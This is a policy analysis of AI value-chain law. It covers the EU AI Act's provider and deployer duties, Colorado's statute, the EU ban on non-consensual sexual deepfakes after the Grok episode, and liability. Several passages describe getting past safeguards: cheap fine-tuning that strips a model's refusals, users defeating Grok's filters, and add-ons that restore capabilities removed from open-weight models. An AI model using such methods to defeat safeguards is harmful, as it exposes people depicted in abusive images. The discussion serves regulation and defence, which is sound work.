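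The reporting deadline runs from when the company becomes aware of the incident or, under the Code, from when it learns that its model was involved. A provider that never learns of an incident therefore faces no deadline. The Code partly addresses this by asking signatories to look for incidents in sources such as news and police reports, and to tell users and downstream companies how to report them.

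### What providers can't see without reports from deployers

Even a provider with full logs can see only that its model suggested a dose, not whether a nurse gave it or what happened to the patient. If the homework app gives a pupil harmful advice, the parents will complain to the school, and the school may complain to the app company, but neither complaint goes to the model provider. When a cloud host runs the model, or the customer has zero retention, the provider may not have the logs either.

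Rare faults are especially hard for a single app company to recognise. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in one of every 100,000 conversations, and 200 companies each run an app that handles 50,000 conversations a year. Each company will see the fault about once every two years and will probably treat it as a fluke, although it happens about 100 times a year across all 200 apps. If each company adds its own filter after its first complaint without telling the provider, most pupils will stay exposed for months or years, and the provider will never learn that its model needs retraining.

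Deployers have reasons not to report problems. A report may reveal that they switched off a filter or uploaded records they should have protected, and it could lead the provider to suspend them. Schools and clinics also have to remove personal details before they share a conversation. A provider can make reporting easier by naming a contact, asking only for the model version, the system prompt, the exchange and the outcome, and promising not to punish deployers for honest mistakes. It could also tell other deployers what it learned from a report, which would give them a reason to send their own.

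## How the EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers

The EU AI Act, the main European law on AI, gives providers the heaviest duties and deployers lighter ones. It was adopted in 2024 and is taking effect in stages, though legislators have postponed a large part of it. A company that buys an AI tool and gives it a new purpose may take over the provider's duties, sometimes without realising it.

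### Duties at three layers

The Act has separate rules for the general-purpose model, the AI system built on it, and the organisation that deploys the system. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) gives GPT as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. OpenAI provides both, while Microsoft's Copilot is a system built on another company's model.

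Under the European Commission's guidance, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must also test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. Providers of models below that level are exempt from the documentation duties if the weights are public and the licence is free and open.

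At the system layer, most duties concern high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety check, as many medical devices do, or because it helps keep such a product safe. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is on a list covering eight areas, including education and employment. An app that explains homework is not on the list, but it probably would be if it also marked pupils' work and used the marks to steer what they learn next.

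The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable data, document how it works, design it for human oversight and make it accurate and secure. Before selling it, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the system meets these requirements. For most of the high-risk purposes listed in the Act, the provider can do this check itself.

The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell the provider about risks it discovers, and tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess the system's effect on people's rights before first using it.

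| Duties | Who has them | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices; help staff understand AI | Providers and deployers | Since 2 February 2025, with bans on some sexual imagery added on 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | Model providers | Since 2 August 2025, with fines since 2 August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| Disclose and mark AI-generated content | Providers and deployers | Since 2 August 2026, with four more months for marking by older systems |
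| High-risk rules for listed purposes, such as hiring and education | Providers and deployers | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers and deployers | From 2 August 2028 |

The two future dates come from the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Regulation 2026/1744), which entered into force on 27 July 2026. Legislators delayed the high-risk rules mainly because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

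If a provider puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the provider can keep selling new copies of the same version. A recruiting tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside the rules for years, which gives its maker a reason to launch early and then avoid major improvements. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

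### How a customer becomes the provider

Article 25 moves the provider's duties to another company in three situations, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). This happens when the company puts its own name on a high-risk system already on sale, substantially modifies such a system, or gives a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose assistant, a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A company that only rebrands a system can agree by contract that the original provider will keep the duties.

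A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a retailer that buys a high-risk system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The HR department starts using it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. The vendor assessed none of these changes, so the retailer has probably become the provider, in which case it needs a new conformity assessment.

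Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might retrain the system on the past year's applications, or use the vendor's settings page to adjust how much each skill counts. Adjusting the settings adds no code or data, but it can change who reaches the shortlist.

The vendor partly controls whether a customer's change counts as a substantial modification, because changes that the vendor planned for in its assessment do not. The vendor remains responsible for the settings it assesses. Assessing only a few saves it work but makes its customers more likely to become providers by accident. A customer should therefore ask which changes the assessment covers before adjusting anything.

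The test also works poorly when several systems depend on one another. In another of Schnurr's examples, one system scores a hospital patient's surgical risk, and a second vendor's system uses the score to set how easily its ward alarms go off. The first vendor retrains its system as planned, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the alarm system was tested with the old scores, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither vendor has substantially modified its own product, so Article 25 doesn't give anyone new duties. The hospital is in the best position to notice the problem, because it uses both systems and can test them together after an update.

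### A recruiting tool and an informal assistant

A general-purpose assistant usually has no conformity assessment to compare a change with, so its legal status depends on its purpose. Schnurr imagines a company that licenses an assistant and builds a recruiting tool on it. The tool sends the assistant a job description, a batch of CVs and a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has changed nothing inside the assistant. This is sensible because the company chose the purpose, wrote the prompt, and can test whether the rankings are unfair to older applicants, for example.

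A second company gives the same assistant to all its staff. Its HR employees rank applicants themselves but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and degrees. Management never decided to use it for hiring. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this company has become a provider, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems.

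That warning fits the interests of some of the paper's backers. The paper is part of a series from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, and the series received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. The concern is still reasonable, since a small employer could hardly be expected to carry out a conformity assessment just because one manager pasted some CVs into an AI system. But an applicant can miss out on a job because an AI summary left out a qualification, whether or not the employer planned to use AI.

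Under one of the Act's exceptions, a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only does preparatory work. Summarising a CV for a recruiter who also reads the original fits this exception fairly well. Comparing candidates fits less well, because the exception never covers systems that profile people, and profiling includes using personal data to evaluate someone's performance at work.

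The best test of whether an employer takes on a provider's duties is probably whether it has organised the use of an AI assistant for hiring. If it gives recruiters a standard prompt for comparing applicants, or expects them to rely on the results, it has given the assistant a hiring purpose. A serious weakness of this test is that an employer could avoid those duties by letting staff improvise, which is less safe than giving everyone a tested prompt. Regulators could reduce that incentive by also counting informal use that managers know about and allow to continue.

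Agents make it harder to decide who is responsible, because an agent can take on a new purpose that nobody chose. For example, an agent with access to a company's files might start ranking applicants when asked to plan next year's staffing. Schnurr thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to such cases and leaves open whether the agent's provider or the employer should be responsible. The employer can avoid the problem by not giving the agent access to applicants' files.

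### What the first provider must hand over

When Article 25 makes another company the provider, the first provider no longer has that role for the changed system. But it must help its successor comply. The 2024 text required it to share necessary information and reasonably expected technical access, without explaining what those were. The 2026 amendment adds that, where relevant, the first provider must:

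- supply enough technical documentation to assess whether the system complies
- tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes
- give it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

For the recruiting tool, this could mean sharing tests of whether the assistant treats CVs differently when only the names change. The provider might also have to warn that the assistant tends to overlook details in long documents, and keep one version available until the recruiting company finishes its tests.

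The amendment also makes breaches of these duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two figures.

The first provider does not have these duties if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A good argument for this exemption is that the maker of a general-purpose assistant can't prepare documents for every purpose its customers might invent, and that without the exemption any customer could impose new legal duties on it. The maker may not know that a customer has changed the purpose, since the Act does not appear to require the customer to tell it. In his paper on information sharing, Schnurr warns that suppliers who face uncertain or excessive demands may refuse to serve high-risk fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot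 of good.

The argument against the exemption is that a provider can use it too easily. It can add one sentence to its terms, keep collecting fees from a company that ignores it, and leave that company to assess a system it can't inspect. The applicants the tool ranks have no say in this.

The European Commission's draft guidelines would make such a sentence less useful. They address a related question, whether the original system was already high-risk. Under the draft, a ban on high-risk uses is not enough to avoid that classification if the provider's examples or product positioning promote them. Suppose an assistant's terms forbid ranking job applicants, but its maker advertises on its website that a customer hired faster with it. The maker could then be the provider of a high-risk system itself. Regulators may well interpret the exemption in Article 25 the same way, although the draft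 doesn't address it. The guidelines will not be binding even in their final form.

The same draft treats a provider as intending high-risk uses if it markets an assistant for general use without consistently excluding them. Few companies would want to put a general assistant through a conformity assessment for hiring, exams and credit at once, so most will probably write clear exclusions. Those exclusions may also free them from helping customers who build high-risk tools anyway, so the rule could leave those customers with less information.

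The customers would still have two other ways to get help. The provider of a general-purpose model must explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it, even if the provider rules out high-risk uses. This duty doesn't include access for testing. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on what information, access and other help the suppliers will give.

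The paragraph about suppliers has no exemption for those that have ruled out high-risk use. Schnurr finds it unclear whether a supplier that is exempt as the first provider would still have to cooperate as the supplier of a component. The wording suggests that it would, because the exemption applies only to the paragraph that contains it. In practice, the supplier could close the customer's account and refuse to sign an agreement, and the customer would have to find another supplier.

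Written agreements are also hard to arrange in long or changing supply chains. A company that rents a model through a cloud host may have a contract with the host but not with the model's developer, who knows the most about the model's faults. An agent may choose a search engine or another web service while it is working, so the service's owner may not know that the service has become part of a high-risk system. The Act exempts suppliers of free and open-source tools from the written agreement, but Schnurr notes that web services are often free to use without being open source.

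Article 25 is among the postponed rules, so a company that builds a recruiting tool today can't yet use it to demand anything from the assistant's provider. The company should negotiate for documents and test access before it signs a contract.

### Fine-tuned models and the one-third test

A company that retrains a general-purpose model can also take on duties at the model layer. In the European Commission's view, this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the original took 6 × 10^25 operations, the indicative threshold is:

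(6 × 10^25) / 3 = 2 × 10^25 operations

A homework company that fine-tunes this model with 10^21 operations uses one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. Even a company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its changes and new training data.

If the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set fallback thresholds at a third of the levels the Act and the guidelines use to classify models. These are about 3.3 × 10^24 operations if the original model poses systemic risk and about 3.3 × 10^22 if it doesn't. The homework company's fine-tuning would use about 1/3,300 of the higher threshold or 1/33 of the lower one.

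Computing is a convenient measure because a company can estimate it before it starts training. The high threshold also exempts the many businesses that adapt models for harmless purposes. But computing measures only the size of a change, so a company could exceed the threshold by teaching a model several new languages without making it any more dangerous.

The opposite error is more worrying. Someone can remove a model's refusals with far less computing than the threshold at which the Commission would normally treat them as the model's provider. The best defences added after pretraining, the kind that protect a model's refusals, last only several hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning. Models trained on filtered data resisted a much longer attack in *Deep Ignorance*, but even that attack used only 300 million tokens, compared with 550 billion in the original training. Since each token takes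 roughly the same amount of computing, the attack used about one 1,800th of the original computing, or one 600th of the threshold.

A lower threshold would cover thousands of harmless modifiers and still miss the people who cause most concern, since someone who deliberately publishes a model without safeguards is unlikely to file documentation. A better test would check whether the changed model still refuses requests the original refused. That would most help honest companies, which can weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they train it on ordinary material.

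The Commission could move in this direction without new legislation. Under its 2025 guidelines, the test is whether a modification significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the amount of computing used is only an indicator. At the system level, Schnurr lists reconfigured filters and altered safety thresholds among the changes that can affect how risky a high-risk system is. But if someone uses a small amount of training to remove a model's refusals and offers it without a high-risk purpose, neither Article 25 nor the one-third test is likely to apply.

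### The AI Office and the promised guidelines

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine their providers. It can also demand information, evaluate a model, and require its provider to restrict or withdraw it.

The 2026 amendment also gave the AI Office sole authority over providers of many AI systems. The Office supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. National authorities still supervise some sensitive areas, including AI in regulated products and most systems run by banks or the police. The AI Office can inspect a company's premises in the EU and order the company to give access to its systems and preserve data. If a company disobeys certain orders, the Office can impose penalties for each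 day of delay, up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

OpenAI therefore answers to the AI Office for ChatGPT, but a separate company that builds a homework app on the same model answers to a national authority, as does the school that uses the app. If the app gives harmful advice because of both a weakness in the model and a badly written system prompt, each regulator may see only part of the problem. The national authority can ask the AI Office to obtain the model's documentation, which should help if the authority realises it needs it.

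Companies are still waiting for guidance on much of Article 25. In *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, Duball dates the draft guidelines on classification to 19 May 2026. In that draft, the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists these and guidelines on substantial modification among the promised documents. The AI Office may also recommend standard contract terms for suppliers and providers of high-risk systems.

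The value-chain guidelines will be most useful if they settle difficult cases, such as HR staff comparing applicants informally, and specify where a provider must state that it excludes high-risk use. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates adds up to a substantial modification. This would stop companies from avoiding a new assessment by splitting a large change into small ones, but it would add work for companies whose updates are harmless.

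### Colorado's developers and deployers

Colorado has a narrower law that also divides duties between the company that makes a tool and the one that uses it. It replaces the state's 2024 AI Act, which never took effect. The new law was signed on 14 May 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave that date on 20 November.

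The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services. Developers must tell deployers a tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it, its known limitations and how people should review its results. They must also give notice of important updates. These duties resemble those in Article 25, but they apply from the first sale and don't depend on a customer taking over as provider.

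Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain the tool's part in it. The person can then ask for help correcting inaccurate data and for a human review, where one is commercially reasonable.

Colorado's law is clearer than the EU's about informal use in HR. It excludes tools that an individual uses only to summarise, organise or present information for human review. If an AI assistant ranks or scores applicants and this affects who gets the job, the employer will probably have a deployer's duties. The assistant's developer must give the employer documentation only if somebody marketed, configured, sold or licensed the assistant for such decisions.

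The law also excludes general chatbots, but only if a usage policy forbids using their output in these decisions and nobody advertises, configures or intends the chatbot for that purpose. As in the Commission's draft, a written ban alone is not enough. If an unrelated company changes a tool's intended use, the earlier developer is no longer responsible as its developer, and the law's list of developer duties doesn't include helping that company.

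Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the law voids contract clauses that would make someone else pay for a party's own discriminatory use of these tools. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, so a rejected applicant can't sue under it.

The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that companies should have at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". If the start date holds, an employer that ranks applicants with AI will have duties in Colorado eleven months before the EU's high-risk rules apply to hiring.

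## The EU duty to prevent sexual images made without consent

The amendment that postponed the EU's high-risk rules also added a ban to Article 5 of the AI Act. Since 2 December 2026, providers have had to stop their tools from producing sexual images of real people who have not consented. Websites that turn photographs of people into fake nude images had been spreading for years, but Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, attributes the largest surge in public attention to Grok, the chatbot on the social network X.

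### Grok on X

In late December 2025, X added a button that let people use Grok to edit pictures posted on the site. Elon Musk's company xAI owned both X and Grok. Users did not need the consent of the person pictured, and Grok's account posted results publicly. Users soon made large numbers of sexualised pictures of people who had not consented, including children.

The best-known estimate of the scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced on X over eleven days, starting on 29 December. Software sorted the sample, and staff checked the pictures that seemed to show children. The group estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million images were sexualised, including about 23,000 that appeared to depict children.

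The larger figure has little sampling error, because about 65% of a large sample counted as sexualised. The smaller one rests on about 100 pictures, so it could easily be a fifth too high or too low. The definition matters more than sampling error, because the group counted pictures of people in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. It also did not establish how many pictures showed real people or whether those people had consented. The estimate is good evidence of how freely Grok produced sexualised pictures, but it doesn't show how many were abusive.

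Musk first held users responsible, writing in early January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. That warning may deter people who post under their own names, but they would be punished only after the picture exists. xAI had more control than most providers because it ran the model, the chatbot and the platform, so it could have checked every picture before its own account posted it.

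On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the platform to paying subscribers, while the separate Grok app stayed free. Requiring payment makes users easier to identify but doesn't change what the model will produce. On 14 January X announced that it had blocked sexualised edits of real people for all users. Reuters reporters then tested Grok and got sexualised pictures in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and 29 of 43 later that month, often after telling it that the person had not consented.

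Authorities responded using existing laws. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general followed two days later. On 26 January the European Commission opened proceedings under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. In February, Ireland's privacy regulator began an inquiry and French prosecutors searched X's Paris offices. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had temporarily blocked Grok. Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about genai enabled nonconsensual deepfakes* describes a joint statement in which 61 privacy authorities expressed concern about image generators built into social media.

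A woman depicted in sexual images made without her consent sued xAI in New York in January. The company sued her in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any case there. That argument works only against people who have accepted the terms, and many of the people depicted in such images never did.

These laws left a gap. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026), in *Addition to the AI Act*, a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, point out that the DSA mainly deals with how such content spreads on platforms. It doesn't specify what makers of image tools must prevent, and it does little about apps that deliver the images privately.

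### What Article 5 forbids

The European Union's amendment added two points to the list of banned practices. Point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or that person in sexually explicit activity. The ban applies unless the person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent" to that particular use. Changing the background of an existing intimate picture doesn't count as altering it, because the change exposes nothing more.

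Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. Consent is irrelevant, and the child need not be identifiable. INHOPE, a network of 58 hotlines that take reports of such material, explains in *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) that generators can produce it without starting from a photograph of any child. The exception is for people with a legal right to handle the material, such as police investigating a crime.

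Much of what Grok produced would probably fall outside point (ba), which does not cover a realistic picture of someone partly undressed if no intimate parts show and there is no sexual activity. A provider could therefore obey Article 5 and still let strangers make humiliating pictures of someone. The victim would have to rely on privacy law or national rules about a person's image, which the ban leaves in place.

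A provider can break the ban in two ways. The simpler one is to offer a system whose intended purpose is to make such material. The other applies to general tools, and a regulator has to establish all of the following:

- the system's design, training or features make the forbidden output a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result
- a user can get that result without "significant technical modification"
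- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent the output, allowing for foreseeable misuse, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

One forbidden picture therefore doesn't prove a breach, since the result may not be repeatable. A missing filter doesn't prove one either if the system can't produce such pictures, as with a tool that draws only floor plans.

A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so accidental output doesn't count. A deployer that uses a poorly protected tool for lawful work isn't in breach, even though the tool's provider may be. A school that gives pupils an image tool therefore has no duty under Article 5 to keep its filter strict. The provider should consider this before letting customers switch the filter off, because flipping a switch is hardly a significant technical modification.

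Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, interprets the ban as also covering private individuals. That is doubtful because people who use AI for purely personal purposes aren't deployers under the Act. Someone at home who makes such a picture of a colleague has probably not broken the AI Act, but may have committed a crime. A 2024 directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making and publishing such pictures where this is likely to cause serious harm.

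### Recital 12 and adequate safeguards

Article 5 doesn't define adequate safeguards. Recital 12 of the amendment comes closest to a definition, listing measures that a provider could use. Recitals state the legislators' reasons. They aren't binding on their own, but courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains. How a provider can keep the listed measures working depends on how it releases the system.

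| Measure in recital 12 | On a hosted system | With published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data cleaning, such as removing sexual images from the training data | Provider decides | Stays in each copy until someone retrains it |
| Refusal training | Provider can improve it | Stays until someone trains it away |
| Safe prompt design, guardrails on requests and controls on output | Provider can change them at any time | Whoever runs the copy can drop them |
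| Classifying and filtering content | Provider can check every picture | Whoever runs the copy can drop it |
| Usage restrictions | Provider can suspend an account | Provider has only its licence |
| Detecting abuse | Provider can watch its own traffic | Provider sees no traffic |
| Acting on reports | Provider can fix the system for everyone | Provider can fix only later versions |

For a publisher of model weights, cleaning the training data is the most useful measure on the list, but it can make a model worse at harmless tasks. In 2022, Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, then loosened the filter for the next version within weeks because it had also removed many ordinary pictures of people.

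Under the recital, the measures must first be reasonable for the specific system. They are then adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the forbidden output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider must account for known misuse and for foreseeable ways to bypass its safeguards without significant technical modification. It also needs test results, because merely trusting its filter is unlikely to meet the "demonstrably" requirement.

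The test will get stricter over time. If most large providers adopt a better classifier next summer, a classifier that was adequate in December may no longer be enough. Article 5 requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, which sounds stricter than the recital's wording about reducing its likelihood. Only the article is binding, but reading it to require perfection would ban nearly every image generator. AISI had broken the safeguards of every system it had tested by the end of 2025, although it was testing for other kinds of harm.

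Under Recital 12, a provider is expected to take adequate corrective measures, within what is reasonable for its system, once someone has observed or reported that people are getting around a safeguard. Providers that keep control of the system, for instance by offering it through a website, may also have to track and report misuse within the limits of privacy law. That could require them to keep records of some very sensitive pictures, so a provider should store little more than it needs to recognise repeated attempts.

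Under the allowance for open-source release, regulators should consider how a provider distributes its system when they judge its corrections, because the provider can't fix copies that others have downloaded. The allowance doesn't excuse the provider from building in safeguards before release. Alexandersson also notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply to the practices that Article 5 bans.

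### The rule applied to three cases

Suppose a company hosts an app for retouching holiday photographs. Its filter checks each request but not the finished picture, and one abusive request in 20 gets through. Sexual images aren't the app's purpose, so the ban applies only if the app's safeguards are inadequate. After Grok, the company can hardly say that it didn't foresee the misuse. The result is also reproducible, since someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once if each attempt is independent. The company also left out a well-established safeguard, which is to check finished pictures. It has very probably broken the ban.

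The company then adds a second filter that catches 98% of the forbidden pictures the first one misses. If users make 10,000 abusive requests a month, the number that succeed falls from 500 to 10. Neither the article nor the recital gives a figure for how effective the filters must be. A regulator should accept this result if comparable apps do no better and the company investigates the ten failures. If the company refused to investigate them, it would fail the duty to correct misuse, however good its filters were.

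The company has much the same duty if it rents its model from someone else. The ban applies to AI systems, and the company is the provider of the app, so it can't excuse the missing check by blaming the model.

Third parties can alter an open-weight model after its release. For example, a laboratory might publish an image model after removing most sexual images from its training data. A hobbyist could then train a small add-on file that restores the model's ability to generate sexual images, and post the file online. Someone else could combine the two and charge website visitors to turn photographs of people into fake nudes.

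The operator of a nudifier website is the easiest to judge, because the site exists to produce the forbidden images. Such sites are common. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined the ten most visited and found that at least two sent users' photographs to a model the sites labelled as Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

Alexandersson thinks that offering a finished system built for this purpose can fall under the ban, but finds it less clear that the ban covers the hobbyist, who distributes only weights. Article 5 refers to systems, and a file of parameters with no interface may not be one. If that reading prevails, the hobbyist could supply many websites while their operators bear all the legal risk.

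Whether the laboratory is responsible depends on what "significant technical modification" means. If significance is judged by effect, removing a safeguard always counts, and the laboratory is not responsible. If it is judged by effort, loading a ready-made add-on may not count, because it takes only a few clicks. Before the text was final, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann argued that whoever removes a safeguard should be liable. Köver reports that the new rules follow this principle and treat the altered system as a separate development. That is the fairer result when the laboratory took real precautions, since anyone can write an add-on after release. It should not protect a laboratory whose only safeguard was a filter that users could turn off in the settings.

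The laboratory still has to do what it reasonably can once it learns of the add-on. It could ask hosting sites to remove the file, and it could make its next model harder to alter.

Suppose an advertising studio uses a hosted image tool whose safeguards match the best available. Its staff get around them and make a sexual picture of an actress for a campaign without her consent. The studio, as the deployer, has broken the ban because it used the system for that purpose. The provider has not broken it if its safeguards took foreseeable workarounds into account.

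Suppose the studio's method then spreads on internet forums and the provider hears of it. The filter has not changed, but the provider now knows that ordinary users can defeat it. If the provider does nothing for months, it will also be in breach.

### Objections to the ban

The vague standard is a serious problem because a company needs to know what to build before it can comply. When the ban took effect, the Commission's guidelines on it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Regulators have good reason not to prescribe particular filters, since a fixed list of measures would soon be out of date and would reward companies for following a checklist. But they can still describe how they will test the filters. The final guidelines would help small companies most if they set out a standard set of attempts to generate these images and an acceptable failure rate.

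In their joint position *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the digital-rights network EDRi and eight other organisations accept that sexual images made without consent cause severe harm. But they warn that a broad ban could affect consensual adult expression, sex workers, sexual-health information and security research. They also argue that a provider should not be liable merely because somebody can jailbreak or adapt a general-purpose system.

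The final text excludes cartoonish pictures, images of people who can't be identified, and medical or clothing try-on tools used with the person's consent. Doctors may also use such medical tools in an emergency on a patient who can't consent. A provider with adequate safeguards isn't liable for every jailbreak.

Providers still have an incentive to block too much. They risk a huge fine for letting forbidden pictures through, but no fine under this rule for refusing to illustrate a leaflet on breast cancer. Large companies will probably block nearly all nudity because that is the cheapest way to avoid fines. Regulators could reduce that pressure by publishing examples of lawful pictures that a good filter should allow.

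Another objection is that legislators added the ban to a package meant to simplify the AI Act. EDRi argues that they should instead have used Article 112, which already lets the Commission review the list of banned practices every year, with proper consultation. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) shows that governments were divided over the addition in February. Ireland supported it but asked for careful drafting, and Slovenia warned against duplicating existing law. Finland opposed additions that might delay the package, while Belgium backed the aim of the Spanish proposal provided it caused no delay.

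The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) announced Parliament's approval in June, about five months after the worst of the Grok affair. Supporters could fairly argue that an annual review would have left the gap open longer while the tools were in wide use. But the hurry probably explains why the text doesn't define "significant technical modification", the phrase on which the open-weight cases depend.

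### Enforcement and fines

The AI Office supervises Grok because xAI built both the model and the chatbot, and because X is a very large online platform. National authorities supervise most deployers, as well as small sites that run somebody else's open-weight model. If a national authority suspects a provider that only the AI Office can pursue, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has up to four months to say whether it will. Based on the Grok estimate, a popular tool could produce tens of millions of sexualised images in that time.

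Several countries missed the Act's August 2025 deadline for setting up their authorities. Germany's Federal Network Agency took on the role only in summer 2026. Köver, citing *Tagesspiegel*, reports that the agency received more than 40 new posts for the role. In a country with no working authority, a victim may have nobody to investigate a small provider. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply* states that people can also enforce the ban directly in court, which helps those who can pay a lawyer and find the operator.

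*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts, so a site that earns €2 million a year would risk at most €140,000, which is less than a month's income. An order to withdraw from the market would matter more to such a site than the fine, if anyone could enforce it.

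On the morning the ban took effect, nine of the ten sites that Mantzarlis examined were still open to visitors in Germany and Italy. The ten sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Their main precaution seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm they had consent. Under Recital 12, a system intended for such pictures should reliably collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent, which a checkbox ticked by the user does not do.

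Many of these sites operate from outside the EU, so the authorities may get further with the mainstream firms the sites rely on, such as Cloudflare and Google. On 2 December the European Commission used the DSA to ask Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta how they keep such tools from spreading. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) recommends that EU law also require hosts, payment providers and domain registrars to check their customers. It also recommends that the ban cover the misuse of open-weight models, and "gateway" sites that link to such tools from a page about a named person.

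Their audit searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. It found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight, all women, had manipulated pictures online at the time, so most of the 50 were counted because of weaker links, such as old search results. But 22 members appeared on gateway pages, which a ban on generators alone might not reach.

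Regulators will also struggle to test the sites. To avoid using a real person's photograph without consent, Mantzarlis uploaded an AI-generated one. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, and six produced a nude result for free. This is strong evidence that the filters are weak, but it doesn't prove a breach, because the person did not exist. Mantzarlis suggests giving testers legal protection to use real photographs donated by volunteers. If a site accepted one without asking the volunteer, the test would show that the site doesn't check consent, without harming anyone.

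## Who is liable for harm, and who should be

A regulator can fine a company or order it to change a tool, but the fine doesn't go to the people the tool harmed. To get compensation, they usually have to sue. The result depends on what kind of harm they suffered, what they can prove and which company in the supply chain they sue.

### Grounds for a claim

Suppose the homework app suggests a chemistry experiment for a pupil to try at home, and the experiment injures her eyes. Her parents could sue for negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. They would have to show that the company owed their daughter a duty of care, fell short of it and so caused the injury. American courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out a precaution is careless if:

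*B* < *P* × *L*

*B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the accident it would prevent, and *L* is the loss if the accident happens. If a filter for dangerous experiments costs $20,000 and would remove a 5% chance of a $1 million injury, the expected loss is $50,000, so the company should have installed the filter.

A claim for defective design concerns the product more than the company's conduct. The parents would argue that a safer design was feasible, such as an app that takes experiments only from a list a teacher has checked. A failure-to-warn claim concerns a danger that the company knew or should have known about and that users would not expect. A company can add a warning at little expense, but a twelve-year-old may not read it.

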